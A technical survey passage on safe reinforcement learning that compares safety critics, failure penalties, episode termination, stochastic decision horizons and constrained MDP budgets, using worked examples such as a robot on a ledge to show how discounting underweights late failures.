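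The main experiments, with a simulated point robot and a simulated two-legged runner, replace the cost of 1 on failure with a cost that rises as the agent approaches the failure set. This cost is never below the original, so it makes the estimates more cautious, and it gives the learning algorithm a signal before any failure occurs. The method had far fewer unsafe training runs than the CMDP methods it was compared with. On the runner, however, one simple intervention rule prevented every violation in training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe without the backup.

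### Safety critics

A safety critic is a learned estimate of F for each state and action, usually a neural network. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) train one in a setting where failures are tolerable, then use it to screen actions while the agent learns a harder task. The agent takes only actions whose estimated F is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the least risky action it can find. While learning to speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 metres per second, a simulated four-legged robot fell in around 5% of episodes, about a third as often as with the same learning algorithm and no critic.

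The paper describes the critic as estimating the "true probability" of a future failure, but its Bellman equation is the discounted one above, and its default γ is 0.7. At that value, the mean number of counted steps is 3.3, while the robot's episodes last up to 500 steps. A fall certain to happen in seven steps has F = 0.7⁷ = 0.08, below the default threshold of 0.1.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same equation and states that F equals the probability of a violation only when γ = 1. Its agent has a task policy and a recovery policy, which takes over whenever the estimated F of the task policy's action exceeds a threshold. The following table shows what some settings from the two papers would mean if the critic were exact.

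| Task | γ | Threshold on F | Latest certain failure above the threshold | Largest constant hazard allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot (Srinivasan and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 6 steps ahead | 4.8% per step |
| Maze, both recovery methods (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead | 18% per step |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm, model-based recovery (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | 0.85 | 0.25 | 8 steps ahead | 5.9% per step |
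| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles (Thananjeyan and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead | 4.3% per step |

These critics detect failures only a few steps ahead, but they can still be useful. The agent consults the critic at every step, so a range of six steps is enough if the agent can always recover when a failure is six steps away. This is plausible for a walking robot that is losing its balance, but not for a car that needs ten steps to brake.

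A short range also does not address small risks that recur. On the ledge, with γ = 0.7, always taking the outer track has an F of 0.016, so a critic with a threshold of 0.1 would approve it every time until the robot tipped. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that their screening keeps the discounted failure probability below the threshold, but the proof assumes that every state outside the failure set has some chance of leading to another state outside it. The tipping state violates this assumption. Even where the assumption holds, the guarantee covers only the discounted probability, not the chance of ever failing.

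Thananjeyan and colleagues found that raising γ, the obvious remedy, spread high values of F so far from the obstacles that the critic could no longer separate safe states from unsafe ones. The ledge example suggests why. Suppose the critic evaluates a robot that always takes the outer track. At γ = 0.7, F is 0.016 on the ledge and 0.7 when tipping. At γ = 0.999, the values are 0.91 and 0.999. Both approach 1 as γ does, because this robot will eventually fall wherever it starts. If the critic instead evaluates a robot that takes the inner track from the next step on, F is zero for entering the ledge and γ for tipping, so raising γ sharpens the contrast.

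Much therefore depends on which policy's future behaviour the critic evaluates. Srinivasan and colleagues would ideally evaluate the screened policy, but they compute the training targets with unscreened actions because the critic rejected too many safe actions early in training. Li and colleagues instead evaluate a separate policy trained only to maximise S. Their method kept speed-limit violations near zero on a simulated runner, including on 30 new tasks with different target speeds, while a method that limited expected cost did not. However, a runner exceeds a speed limit soon after the action that causes the violation, so these tasks do little to test how well the discounted estimate handles delayed failures.

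Another response to error is to bias the critic towards caution. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the probability of failure, so that its mistakes tend to rule out safe actions rather than admit dangerous ones. This protects against estimation error but not against discounting. An estimate can be well above F and still far below the probability of ever failing. For the agent that is certain to fail, F is 0.047, so an estimate of twice F would be only 0.094.

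*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) avoids small numbers by treating almost-sure safety as a yes-or-no property. Its algorithm initially marks every state-action pair as safe. It permanently marks a pair as unsafe once it observes the pair leading to damage, or to a state where every action is already marked unsafe. The method has no discount or threshold to choose. If the algorithm can sample any pair, the expected number of samples needed to find all the unsafe pairs is finite, but the paper's bound on that number is inversely proportional to the smallest non-zero transition probability. An unsafe transition with a one-in-a-million probability can therefore take millions of samples to find. The algorithm also has to cause some damage to learn.

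Without the discount, the Bellman operator is no longer a contraction. *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator* (Castellano and Min, 2024) finds that the binary Bellman equation for deterministic systems can have several solutions. Each of them, except one spurious solution, describes a region in which the agent can avoid failure forever.

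## Penalising failure and ending the episode

A designer can also put F straight into the reward, by charging the agent a penalty p when it enters the failure set. A run that fails at step τ then loses pγ^τ, so the agent maximises

expected discounted return − pF.

This is an ordinary decision problem with one extra negative reward, so standard algorithms apply unchanged. Whether the solution is safe depends on p. In the ledge problem, the inner track is still worth 0.5/(1−γ), while the outer track is worth (1 − 0.01γ²p)/(1 − 0.99γ). The robot keeps to the inner track if p is above about 0.51 at γ = 0.99, or about 56 at γ = 0.9. The required penalty is about a hundred times larger at γ = 0.9, mainly because the future rewards lost in a fall are discounted so heavily.

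### Why a finite penalty can suffice

Massiani and colleagues prove in *Safe Value Functions* that, in a deterministic system, there is a finite penalty above which every optimal policy for the penalised problem avoids failure from every state in the safe set. Each of these policies also earns as much as any safe policy can. The paper calls a value function with this property a safe value function. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded, that an optimal policy exists, and that an agent outside the safe set can delay failure only for a limited time.

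For rewards between 0 and 1, a sufficient penalty follows from a short argument. Suppose failure comes at most N steps after the agent's last step in the safe set. At that last step, the agent could have stayed in the safe set forever, for a return of at least 0. By leaving, it earns at most 1/(1−γ) in rewards and pays at least pγ^N for the failure. Leaving is therefore the worse choice if

p > 1/((1−γ)γ^N).

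The argument allows for rewards that continue after failure. If rewards stop at failure, the formula of Massiani and colleagues gives a lower threshold, with 1 − γ^(N+1) instead of 1 in the numerator.

| γ | N = 100, rewards continue | N = 100, rewards stop | N = 500, rewards continue | N = 500, rewards stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 376,000 | 376,000 | 8 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²³ |
| 0.99 | 273 | 174 | 15,200 | 15,100 |
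| 0.999 | 1,105 | 106 | 1,650 | 650 |

The factor 1/γ^N undoes the discount on a failure N steps away, and it dominates when N is much larger than the effective horizon. In theory, penalties above the threshold do no harm. A safe policy never incurs them, so the best value inside the safe set is the same for p = 300 as for p = 3 million.

The size of the penalty needed also depends on the reward function, and a γ closer to 1 does not always make a penalty more effective. In one example from the paper, a robot on a shelf receives a reward of −1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, five units away, and 1 per unit of time while falling, which takes one unit. If the weight of a reward shrinks by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 0.2 units of time, the penalty has to exceed 59. If it shrinks that much every 1.5 units, 4.2 is enough. With hardly any discounting, the threshold rises towards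 6, because a robot at the rim counts the full −5 for the walk and the full 1 for the fall.

In another example, a satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and γ is 0.6. With a reward of 1 for being at the desired position at rest, any positive penalty makes the value function safe. If the reward is 1 for being near that position at any speed, the satellite can earn it while already speeding towards failure. The smallest safe penalty is then 111. For a reward that instead falls as speed and thrust increase, it is 136.

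A designer who can recognise a lost state can use a smaller penalty by applying it there instead of at the eventual failure. At γ = 0.99, moving the penalty from 500 steps after the mistake to 100 steps after it reduces the sufficient penalty from 15,200 to 273.

The time limit on failure always exists in a deterministic system with finitely many states, since an agent that could revisit a lost state could repeat the same loop forever without failing. Systems with smooth continuous dynamics have no such limit. A pendulum just past the point of no return takes longer to fall the closer it starts to that point, so no single N limits the time to failure from every start. Massiani and colleagues argue that such models are unrealistic so close to the boundary, and suggest approximating them with models that do have a limit.

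### Random dynamics and learned values

In a deterministic system, an agent leaves the safe set only by choosing an action that is certain to lead out of it. With random dynamics, an action may have only a small probability q of leading out, and the agent weighs a guaranteed gain against q times the penalty. If the outer track had a 0.1% chance of tipping the robot at each step, the penalty needed at γ = 0.99 would be about 460 instead of 0.51. If the chance were one in a million, the penalty would have to be about 510,000.

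With finitely many states and actions, some finite penalty still works. Let m be the smallest positive discounted failure probability the agent can incur by taking an action in the safe set and then minimising F. The earlier argument still holds with m in place of γ^N, so p > 1/((1−γ)m) is enough. But m depends on the rarest dangerous transition, which the designer may never have observed.

When the choice of actions is continuous, there may be no penalty large enough to prevent failure. Suppose the robot could walk at any distance from the rim, and a track with tipping probability q gave √q more reward per step than the inner track. For any fixed penalty, the extra reward exceeds the expected penalty when q is small enough. The best policy then takes a tiny risk at every step, and the robot eventually falls.

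Larger penalties can also do harm if no state is perfectly safe. As p grows, minimising F becomes the agent's only objective, which can favour a late but certain failure over a small risk of early failure. For such systems, Massiani and colleagues suggest limiting the risk explicitly.

A penalty alone cannot express such a limit. In their example, γ is 0.1 and the agent chooses between a safe action and a risky one that leads to failure, with a limit of 0.01 on the discounted failure probability. The best policy within the limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. If the penalty is below 10, the agent maximises its reward by always taking the risky action, and if it is above 10, by never taking it. At exactly 10, every mixture of the two actions is equally good, so the agent has no reason to choose the risky action 10% of the time rather than at any other rate.

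Approximate learning causes a different problem because the theorem relies on the values of safe and lost states being independent. A neural network uses the same parameters for both, so fitting a large negative value on one side of the boundary can distort the values on the other. With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 15,200, an error of 1% of the penalty is 152, which is more than the full range of task values (0 to 100). Large penalties can also discourage exploration. Massiani and colleagues therefore expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best in practice, and they leave open whether any finite penalty guarantees safety for a policy represented by a network.

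### Policies that keep some randomness

Many popular algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, add a bonus for entropy, which measures how randomly the agent chooses actions. A parameter called the temperature sets the size of the bonus. The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/temperature), where Q is the action's value including future bonuses. This probability is never zero, so no finite penalty makes the policy completely safe.

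In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues prove an approximate version of the penalty theorem for finite deterministic systems. For any δ above zero, a large enough finite penalty makes the best policy δ-safe, which limits the risk at each step but not over a lifetime. But when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the policy's mode, which always takes the most probable action, is exactly safe.

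The penalty has to grow with the temperature. An unsafe action's probability stays below one in a million if its Q-value is lower than some safe action's by 13.8 times the temperature. If the failure lies 100 steps ahead and γ = 0.99, widening the gap by that much takes an extra penalty of about 38 times the temperature, because the penalty is discounted. In a grid world where the agent walks beside a cliff, raising the temperature eventually overcame any fixed penalty.

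The entropy bonus also helps safety by drawing the agent towards states with many safe actions. A safe policy can choose only among the safe actions, so its entropy in a state is at most the logarithm of their number. This maximum is 1.39 with four safe actions and 1.10 beside a cliff that rules out one of them. In the grid world, the agent kept further from the cliff at higher temperatures.

Experiments tested whether this distance helps when something disturbs the agent's actions. Agents were trained without noise at several temperatures, and the mode of each policy was then run with random noise added to its actions, for 100 episodes per temperature. In one task, a pendulum started upright and earned more the closer it was to a lean of 40°, an angle from which its motor was too weak to recover. Leaning beyond 90° counted as failure and carried a penalty of 90. The agents leaned towards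 the target but stopped short of it, and those trained at higher temperatures stayed closer to upright and withstood stronger noise. A simulated one-legged hopper with a penalty of 500 also became more robust, though its gait slowed, and at high temperatures some training runs produced a hopper that stood still. The evidence for robustness is experimental, as the theorem covers only safety without added noise.

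### Ending the episode

Many training setups have no explicit penalty for failure but end the episode when it happens, so the agent loses any reward it would have received afterwards. Suppose the ledge robot's two tracks gave the same reward and differed only in the outer track's 1% chance of tipping per step. With a reward of 1 per step and γ = 0.99, the inner track has a value of 100 and the outer track 50.3, so the robot prefers the inner track. If the reward is instead −1 per step, to account for energy use, the values are −100 and −50.3. The robot then prefers the outer track because tipping would end the episode and stop the negative rewards.

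Adding a constant b to every reward before failure changes the expected return by

b E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)] = b(1 − F)/(1−γ).

When failure ends the episode, adding a constant b to every reward is equivalent to penalising failure by b/(1−γ), apart from a fixed b/(1−γ) added to every return. In an ordinary infinite-horizon problem, adding a constant doesn't change which policies are optimal, but when episodes can end, it changes how much return the agent loses by ending them. At γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward is equivalent to a penalty of 100. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can delay failure by 500 steps, the designer might have to add as much as 151 to each reward to make avoiding failure optimal.

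The constant has side effects if episodes can also end in success. For example, a delivery robot that earns a positive reward at every step until it arrives has an incentive to delay its arrival, unless the reward for arriving makes up for the later step rewards it gives up.

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) formalise this common practice. Their early-terminated decision process stops as soon as the accumulated cost exceeds a budget, and the agent receives a final reward, which can be negative. For deterministic systems with a fixed number of steps H and no discounting, they prove that a low enough final reward gives the same best policy as the original constraint. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and some policy keeps within the budget, any final reward below −H is enough, because a run that breaks the budget then has a negative total. In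 general, the state has to include the cost so far. In their experiments, they mostly avoid this by stopping at the first cost of any size, even where the task allows some cost.

Ending an episode early saves time the agent would spend in useless states, but also limits what it sees. In a maze lined with lava, an untrained agent dies near the start and rarely reaches the far corridors. A recurrent network, which summarises recent steps, is meant to help the agent generalise to places it has seldom visited. The agent with this network succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one, compared with at most 4 and 2, respectively, for the other methods.

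### Ending it with some probability

A four-legged robot with dozens of limits on its joints and feet breaks at least one at almost every step when it starts to learn. If every violation ended the episode, the robot would never receive a reward. *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations" (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), therefore treats a violation as ending the episode only with some probability. It multiplies the current and all future rewards by 1 minus this probability, which rises with the size of the violation. The simulation continues after a violation, so the robot can learn how to recover. The method assumes that rewards are not negative.

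The termination probability can reach 1 for collisions of the body or knees and for hard footfalls. For the other limits, such as joint torque, its maximum rises from 5% to 25% during training. At γ = 0.99, a policy that incurs a 5% termination probability at every step keeps about 16% of the value it would otherwise have, and at 25% it keeps about 3%. The agent would still choose permanent violation if it yielded more than about 6 times as much reward per step at 5%, or about 34 times as much at 25%. The algorithm also measures each violation relative to the largest recent ones, so the same violation leads to a higher termination probability as the robot improves.

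With over 60 constraint terms, the simulated robot earned an average total reward of 683 on flat ground and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time. A rival constrained method earned 593 and exceeded a limit 8% of the time, while ending the episode at every violation earned no reward. On the real robot, which had to cross stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, Chane-Sane and colleagues report an average success rate of 79%, with torque violations also at 0.5%. That violation rate is good for a torque limit but would be too high for a constraint against falling.

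### When an outside observer ends it

In the methods above, the designer defines what counts as a violation. In the setting of Tennenholtz and colleagues, the agent has to infer this from when the observer stops it. The probability of a stop is a logistic function of the accumulated hidden cost minus a constant. If the constant is 6, an agent with no accumulated cost has a 0.25% chance of being stopped at each step. The chance rises to 4.7% at an accumulated cost of 3 and 50% at 6. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

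Every step that passes without a stop is also evidence about the costs. The agent estimates the costs by maximum likelihood, and the error for each action in each state provably shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action there. In a driving game and several small arcade games, this method did better than only penalising each stop.

This approach is better suited to failures that cause discomfort than to disastrous ones. The error bound grows as the stopping probability approaches 0 or 1, where a small increase in cost hardly changes that probability. If the probability can be as low as one in a million, the bound is 500 times larger than at 50%. The algorithm also deliberately assumes low costs for actions it has rarely tried, so that it will explore them, whereas a conservative safety critic assumes high costs for such actions.

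### Stochastic decision horizons

Milosevic and colleagues work out which constraint a probabilistic ending enforces. In their method, stochastic decision horizons, the number that multiplies γ is a continuation probability α(s, a), equal to 1 unless the agent violates a limit. An agent "survives" a run if it passes this test at every step up to and including the geometric horizon T. The chance of passing the tests up to step t is the product α₀α₁…α_t, so the expected reward at step T, counted only if the agent survives, is

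(1−γ) E[Σ γ^t α₀α₁…α_t r_t].

Apart from the factor 1−γ, this is a discounted return with reward αr and discount factor γα, so an ordinary Bellman equation applies. The constraint is that the probability of surviving to T must be at least some stated level. To enforce it, an algorithm can add a constant Lagrange multiplier η to the reward, giving α(r + η). This multiplier works like the constant b above.

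For some tasks the reward already contains such a constant. If the reward is 1 minus the effort used, the 1 acts as a survival bonus, and the agent may meet the constraint with η = 0. If it does not, the algorithm has to raise η.

When α is 0 at failure and 1 everywhere else, the survival probability is S = 1 − F, so the constraint also gives too little weight to late failures.

In the paper's experiments, α = e^(−λc), where c is the size of the violation and λ sets the severity. Survival then depends on the total violation up to T, but it does not control the expected total, which is what a cost budget limits. If λ = 1 and an agent has a 10% chance of incurring one large cost at the start, its survival probability is about 0.9 whether that cost is 10 or 1,000, but its expected cost rises from 1 to 100.

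α also cannot reflect how much of a budget has been used, because it depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an agent can reach the same state by a route that incurs no cost or by one that uses up its whole budget. It can incur more cost without exceeding the budget only after the first route, but α is the same for both. The one exception to the mismatch between survival and average cost is when the total violation up to T has an exponential distribution. Survival then determines the average violation exactly, and a budget of d is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd).

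The main application is a simulated human body with 90 muscles that has to walk with little effort. The limits cover walking speed, the force on the feet, joint torques and the number of active muscles. With η = 0, the gait's best match to human measurements was 62.9%, compared with 64.6% for an established method that keeps adjusting the weight on effort. The new method reached its best match after 21 million steps and the established one after 90 million. Each method had only three training runs, and the authors, who searched extensively for good limits, caution against treating the difference as a measure of learning speed.

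They also trained a simpler body, with 22 muscles, to maximise survival alone. Its survival probability was 0.683, no higher than the 0.691 it achieved when also minimising effort, so the constant in the reward was enough incentive to survive. But even these well-trained walkers regularly exceeded their limits, which is acceptable for a natural gait, where slightly exceeding a limit does no damage.

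On eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark with a cost limit of 25 per episode, the more cautious of the two algorithms met the limit on six after a million steps, and the other met it on five. On a running task, the second algorithm's cost was 0.2, compared with 979 for an agent without constraints. On a task where a simulated car has to press buttons while avoiding hazards, both algorithms had costs above 300, higher than the unconstrained agent's 250. Methods designed for cost budgets came much closer to the limit, at 32 to 62. After three million steps, the second algorithm's cost on the car task fell to 4, but its average reward was negative.

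## Cost budgets in constrained Markov decision processes

Methods designed for cost budgets keep the safety requirement separate from the reward. In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), every state and action has a cost c as well as a reward r, and the agent solves

maximise E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

The number d is the budget, and costs are usually nonnegative. If every unsafe step has a cost of 1, the expected number of unsafe steps up to the geometric horizon T may not exceed d, because the expected discounted total equals the expected undiscounted total up to T. If the agent instead incurs a cost of 1 only once, on entering the failure set, the constraint is F ≤ d, as in the work of Wagener and colleagues. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is the standard reference for the theory.

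### A linear programme over visits

With finitely many states and actions, the CMDP becomes a linear programme if the unknowns are visit frequencies instead of a policy. The occupancy measure of a policy is

q(s, a) = (1−γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a),

which is the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at time T. The return is the sum of q(s, a) r(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by 1−γ. The discounted cost has the same form, so both are linear in q. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) follows Altman in solving the CMDP this way. With μ for the distribution of starting states, the programme is:

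maximise Σ q(s, a) r(s, a)
subject to Σ q(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1−γ)d,
Σ_a q(s′, a) = (1−γ)μ(s′) + γ Σ q(s, a) P(s′ | s, a) for every state s′,
and q(s, a) ≥ 0.

The equality covers the two ways the agent can be in s′ at time T: either T = 0 and it started there, or the episode continued and it moved there from its previous state. The policy given by the programme's optimal q takes action a in state s with probability q(s, a)/Σ_b q(s, b). *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to countably many states and actions.

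Suppose the ledge robot incurs a cost of 1 when it hits the ground, with γ = 0.99 and d = 0.05. Let x and y be the expected discounted numbers of steps on the outer and inner tracks. The equality for the ledge becomes 0.0199x + 0.01y = 1, the return is x + 0.5y = 50 + 0.005x, and the cost is 0.0098x. The return increases with x, so the optimal policy makes x as large as the budget allows, which gives x = 5.1 and y = 89.8. This policy takes the outer track with probability 5.4% at every step and has a return of 50.03.

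No deterministic stationary policy does as well within the budget, since always taking the outer track exceeds it, with a cost of 0.49, and always taking the inner track leaves it unused. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces. Its corners correspond to deterministic policies, so without a budget some deterministic policy is always optimal. The budget cuts the polytope and creates new corners along its edges, where the policy mixes two actions. Such a corner has at most one non-zero variable per equation, plus one for the budget. Every state the agent visits has at least one non-zero variable, so with a single budget the agent needs to randomise in at most one state.

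### Equal costs, unequal risks

Giving a policy memory of the past does not improve the optimal return in a CMDP. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) draws on earlier proofs that for every policy with memory, some randomised policy without memory has the same occupancy measure, and hence the same return and discounted cost. But the two policies can have very different chances of ever failing. In the ledge problem, each of the following policies has an x of 5.1, so each has a return of 50.03 and a discounted cost of 0.05, and is optimal.

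| Policy | Chance of ever falling |
|---|---|
| Outer track five times, a sixth time with probability 0.33, then inner track forever | 5.2% |
| One random choice at the start: always outer (probability 10.2%) or always inner | 10.2% |
| Outer track with probability 5.4% at every step | 100% |

The linear programme gives the third policy. Nothing in the CMDP favours the first policy, although it is the only one that comes close to being acceptable to a designer who chose 0.05 as a limit on lifetime risk.

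### The Lagrange multiplier

A linear programme needs the transition probabilities and has a variable for every state-action pair. Most learning algorithms instead use a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0 and maximise

expected discounted return − λ(expected discounted cost − d).

For a fixed λ, this is an ordinary decision problem with reward r − λc, so λ acts as the failure penalty p. But the algorithm adjusts λ, raising it while the cost exceeds d and lowering it, though never below zero, while the cost is under d. At its optimal value, λ equals the return gained per unit of extra budget. In the ledge problem this is 0.005/0.0098 = 0.51, which is also the penalty at which the robot switches tracks.

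Paternain, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues (2019) prove in *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* that the best λ gives exactly the optimal constrained return if rewards are bounded and some policy stays strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). If a neural network can only approximate the policies to within ε, the error is at most proportional to ε/(1−γ).

As with a fixed penalty, knowing the best λ is not enough to find the policy, because at λ = 0.51 both tracks are equally good for the robot. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, discuss this "scalarization fallacy" and a related problem in training. As λ moves above and below 0.51, the robot's best policy switches between always taking the inner track and always taking the outer one. The average over training rounds can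 therefore meet the budget while the final policy breaks it. Ding and colleagues prove that the policies converge if the algorithm adds an entropy bonus and a quadratic term in λ, or if it uses "optimistic" updates, which anticipate the next gradient. Training with a slightly stricter budget can then keep the final policy within the original one.

### Averages over starting states and runs

In a CMDP, the best policy depends on the starting-state distribution μ because all starting states share one budget, whereas an ordinary MDP has one policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose 4% of ledge robots start in the tipping state, where a fall has a cost of 0.99. They use about 0.04 of the 0.05 budget, so the robots that start on the ledge must reduce their use of the outer track from 5.4% to 1.1%. If more than 5.05% start in the tipping state, no policy meets the budget.

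Sharing the budget across starting states also allows avoidable failures. A policy that always fails from 5% of starting states, even though acting differently there could prevent it, can still meet the budget if it never fails from the rest. For example, a delivery company could stay within its limit even if every robot at one depot falls.

Haviv's *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a constraint on expected frequencies can make the only optimal policy violate Bellman's principle, by which a policy that is best from the start is also best from every state it reaches. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) works through Haviv's example, which uses long-run averages instead of discounting. An agent may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states on average. With probability one half it enters a region where it earns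 nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states, and otherwise it reaches a state y. At y it can choose an action that earns 10 per step or one that earns 20 but leads to bad states 10% of the time. The second action is allowed if the agent starts at y, but not if it could have entered the first region instead, because the average over both branches would be 15%.

Chong and colleagues restore a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit at y. The first region contributes 10 percentage points to the average, which leaves 2.5 of the 12.5% limit. Since the agent reaches y half the time, its limit there is 5%. This makes the mathematics consistent, but the agent at y gives up the better action because of a region it will never enter. The reverse case is more worrying for safety. If the agent reaches y only 1% of the time and is otherwise perfectly safe, the limit at y becomes 1,250%,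 which allows any behavior there. The constraint can therefore have no effect in rare situations, where a designer may most want it to hold.

An expected cost is also an average over possible episodes, so a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode allows 25 in every episode, or none in 39 of 40 episodes and 1,000 in the other. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Subramanian and Paternain, 2023) objects that every run may contain a violation, which is unacceptable if the violation is hitting a pedestrian.

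### A budget of zero

When costs are nonnegative, a budget of zero avoids all of these problems. If only the failure set has a positive cost, d = 0 is equivalent to almost-sure safety for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. As with F = 0, this is because the expected sum can be zero only if every cost is zero with probability one. This reasoning fails if costs can be negative, since negative costs later in a run can cancel out the cost of an unsafe state, as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters* (Curi, Lederer et al., 2022) illustrates.

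A budget of d = 0 makes the solution hard to compute. No policy can have a cost below zero, so Slater's condition fails. Ding and colleagues bound the optimal multiplier λ by 1/((1−γ)ξ), where ξ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint. At γ = 0.99 and d = 10⁻⁶, ξ is at most 10⁻⁶ and the bound is at least 100 million, while at d = 0 there is no bound. The usual update also stops working as intended at d = 0, because it raises λ whenever the cost is above zero and can never lower it. A policy that keeps some randomness may always have a small cost, in which case λ grows forever.

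As with penalties, a finite multiplier still exists if there are finitely many states and actions, but there may be none if actions are continuous. If the robot earns √q more per step by accepting a tipping probability of q, then at γ = 0.99 a small budget d raises its return by roughly 10√d. The multiplier is the rate at which return increases with the budget, so it is about 5/√d, which is 5,000 at d = 10⁻⁶ and tends to infinity as d tends to zero.

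Castellano and colleagues in effect set the multiplier to infinity from the start. They add log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is 1 if a step causes damage and 0 if not, so a step that causes damage has a reward of minus infinity. They prove that the resulting value of a policy is its ordinary discounted return plus a separate term that is either 0 or minus infinity. The agent can learn the second term without knowing the rewards, and then maximise the return using only actions for which that term is 0.

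### Late violations under a positive budget

Suppose each unsafe step costs 1, with γ = 0.99 and d = 1. A policy that is safe for 459 steps and unsafe at every step after that has a discounted cost of

γ^459 + γ^460 + … = 0.99^459/0.01 ≈ 0.992,

so it meets the budget. At ten steps a second, it is safe for 46 seconds. In terms of the geometric horizon, an episode has about a 1% chance of reaching step 459, and one that does will have about 100 unsafe steps on average, which makes roughly one unsafe step per episode. The same budget would also allow one unsafe step at the very start and none afterwards, or a 1% chance of being unsafe at every step forever.

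A smaller budget only postpones the problem. The number of safe steps required before permanent violation is ln(1/((1−γ)d))/ln(1/γ), rounded up.

| γ | Safe steps required, d = 1 | Safe steps required, d = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 22 | 66 |
| 0.99 | 459 | 917 |
| 0.999 | 6,905 | 11,508 |

At γ = 0.99, cutting the budget d to a hundredth of its value adds 458 safe steps, or 46 seconds. Raising γ to 0.999 adds many more, but for every γ below 1 and every d above zero, some policy stays within the budget even though it eventually becomes unsafe forever.

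Setting the budget on a different scale from the cost can loosen the constraint further. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that many safe reinforcement learning tasks set their limit as an undiscounted total over an episode, and that the budget has to be on the same scale as the cost. An agent that spreads 25 unsafe steps evenly over 1,000 steps has a discounted cost of about 2.5 at γ = 0.99. A designer who uses 25 as the discounted budget would let the agent be unsafe at a quarter of all steps, or 250 per episode.

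### From a budget to a chance constraint

A CMDP algorithm can still limit the probability of failure if the budget is strict enough. Suppose H is the fixed last step of a run (the papers below call it T, but it is not random). By the union bound, the probability of being unsafe at one or more steps up to H is at most the sum of the probabilities for each step, which equals the expected number of unsafe steps. An undiscounted budget of δ expected unsafe steps over the whole run therefore guarantees a failure probability of at most δ. Wachi and colleagues trace this argument to work on planning for robotic space exploration.

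For a discounted cost over an infinite horizon, Paternain and colleagues prove that a budget of

d = δγ^H

keeps the agent safe up to step H with probability at least 1−δ. After H there is no guarantee. This budget equals the threshold on F for the same requirement, but it is harder to meet, because the agent now pays for every unsafe step and not only the first.

The union bound is conservative when one accident makes many steps unsafe, because it adds up the chances of being unsafe at each step as if they belonged to separate accidents. A robot that falls and stays down is unsafe at every later step. If falls are equally likely at any point in a run of 1,000 steps, each adds about 500 unsafe steps on average. With δ = 0.05, the budget then allows a fall in only 0.01% of runs, although the chance constraint would allow 5%. The bound can be nearly exact for a robot that briefly exceeds a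 speed limit and recovers, and it is exact if only the first failure in a run incurs a cost.

The conversion also works in only one direction. A policy that falls halfway through 4% of its 1,000-step runs meets a chance constraint of 5%, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 20, or 400 times the budget. Chen and colleagues show that the best return under the budget is below the best return under the chance constraint by at most λδH/(H+1), where λ is the best multiplier for a constraint on the average fraction of safe steps. A smaller δ shrinks this bound unless λ grows to offset it, which can happen because a stricter constraint is usually harder to satisfy. They avoid the loss in return by deriving a gradient for the failure probability itself, so that an algorithm can limit that probability directly.

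### A test on robots

In Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the conversion uses a discounted cost that stops at H. The agent pays 1 − δ/(H+1) for an unsafe step and receives δ/(H+1) for a safe one, and the expected discounted total has to be at most zero. If it is, the probability of failing by step H is at most δκ, where

κ = (1 − γ^(H+1)) / ((H+1)(1−γ)γ^H).

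The excess over δ is at most δH(1−γ)/(2γ^H). For a fixed H, it vanishes in proportion to 1−γ as γ tends to 1, so Mestres and colleagues describe it as of order δH(1−γ). When H is much longer than the effective horizon, however, the small γ^H in the denominator makes this bound large. Their simulated humanoid trains in ten-second episodes of 500 steps, for which δ = 0.01 would guarantee a failure probability of at most 1.3% at γ = 0.999 and at most 30% at γ = 0.99.

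Replacing δ/(H+1) with the smaller constant δγ^H(1−γ)/(1−γ^(H+1)) removes the excess. The constraint then limits the discounted number of unsafe steps up to H to at most δγ^H, which is the budget of Paternain and colleagues without the steps after H. At γ = 0.99 and H = 500, the new constant is 30 times smaller than the original.

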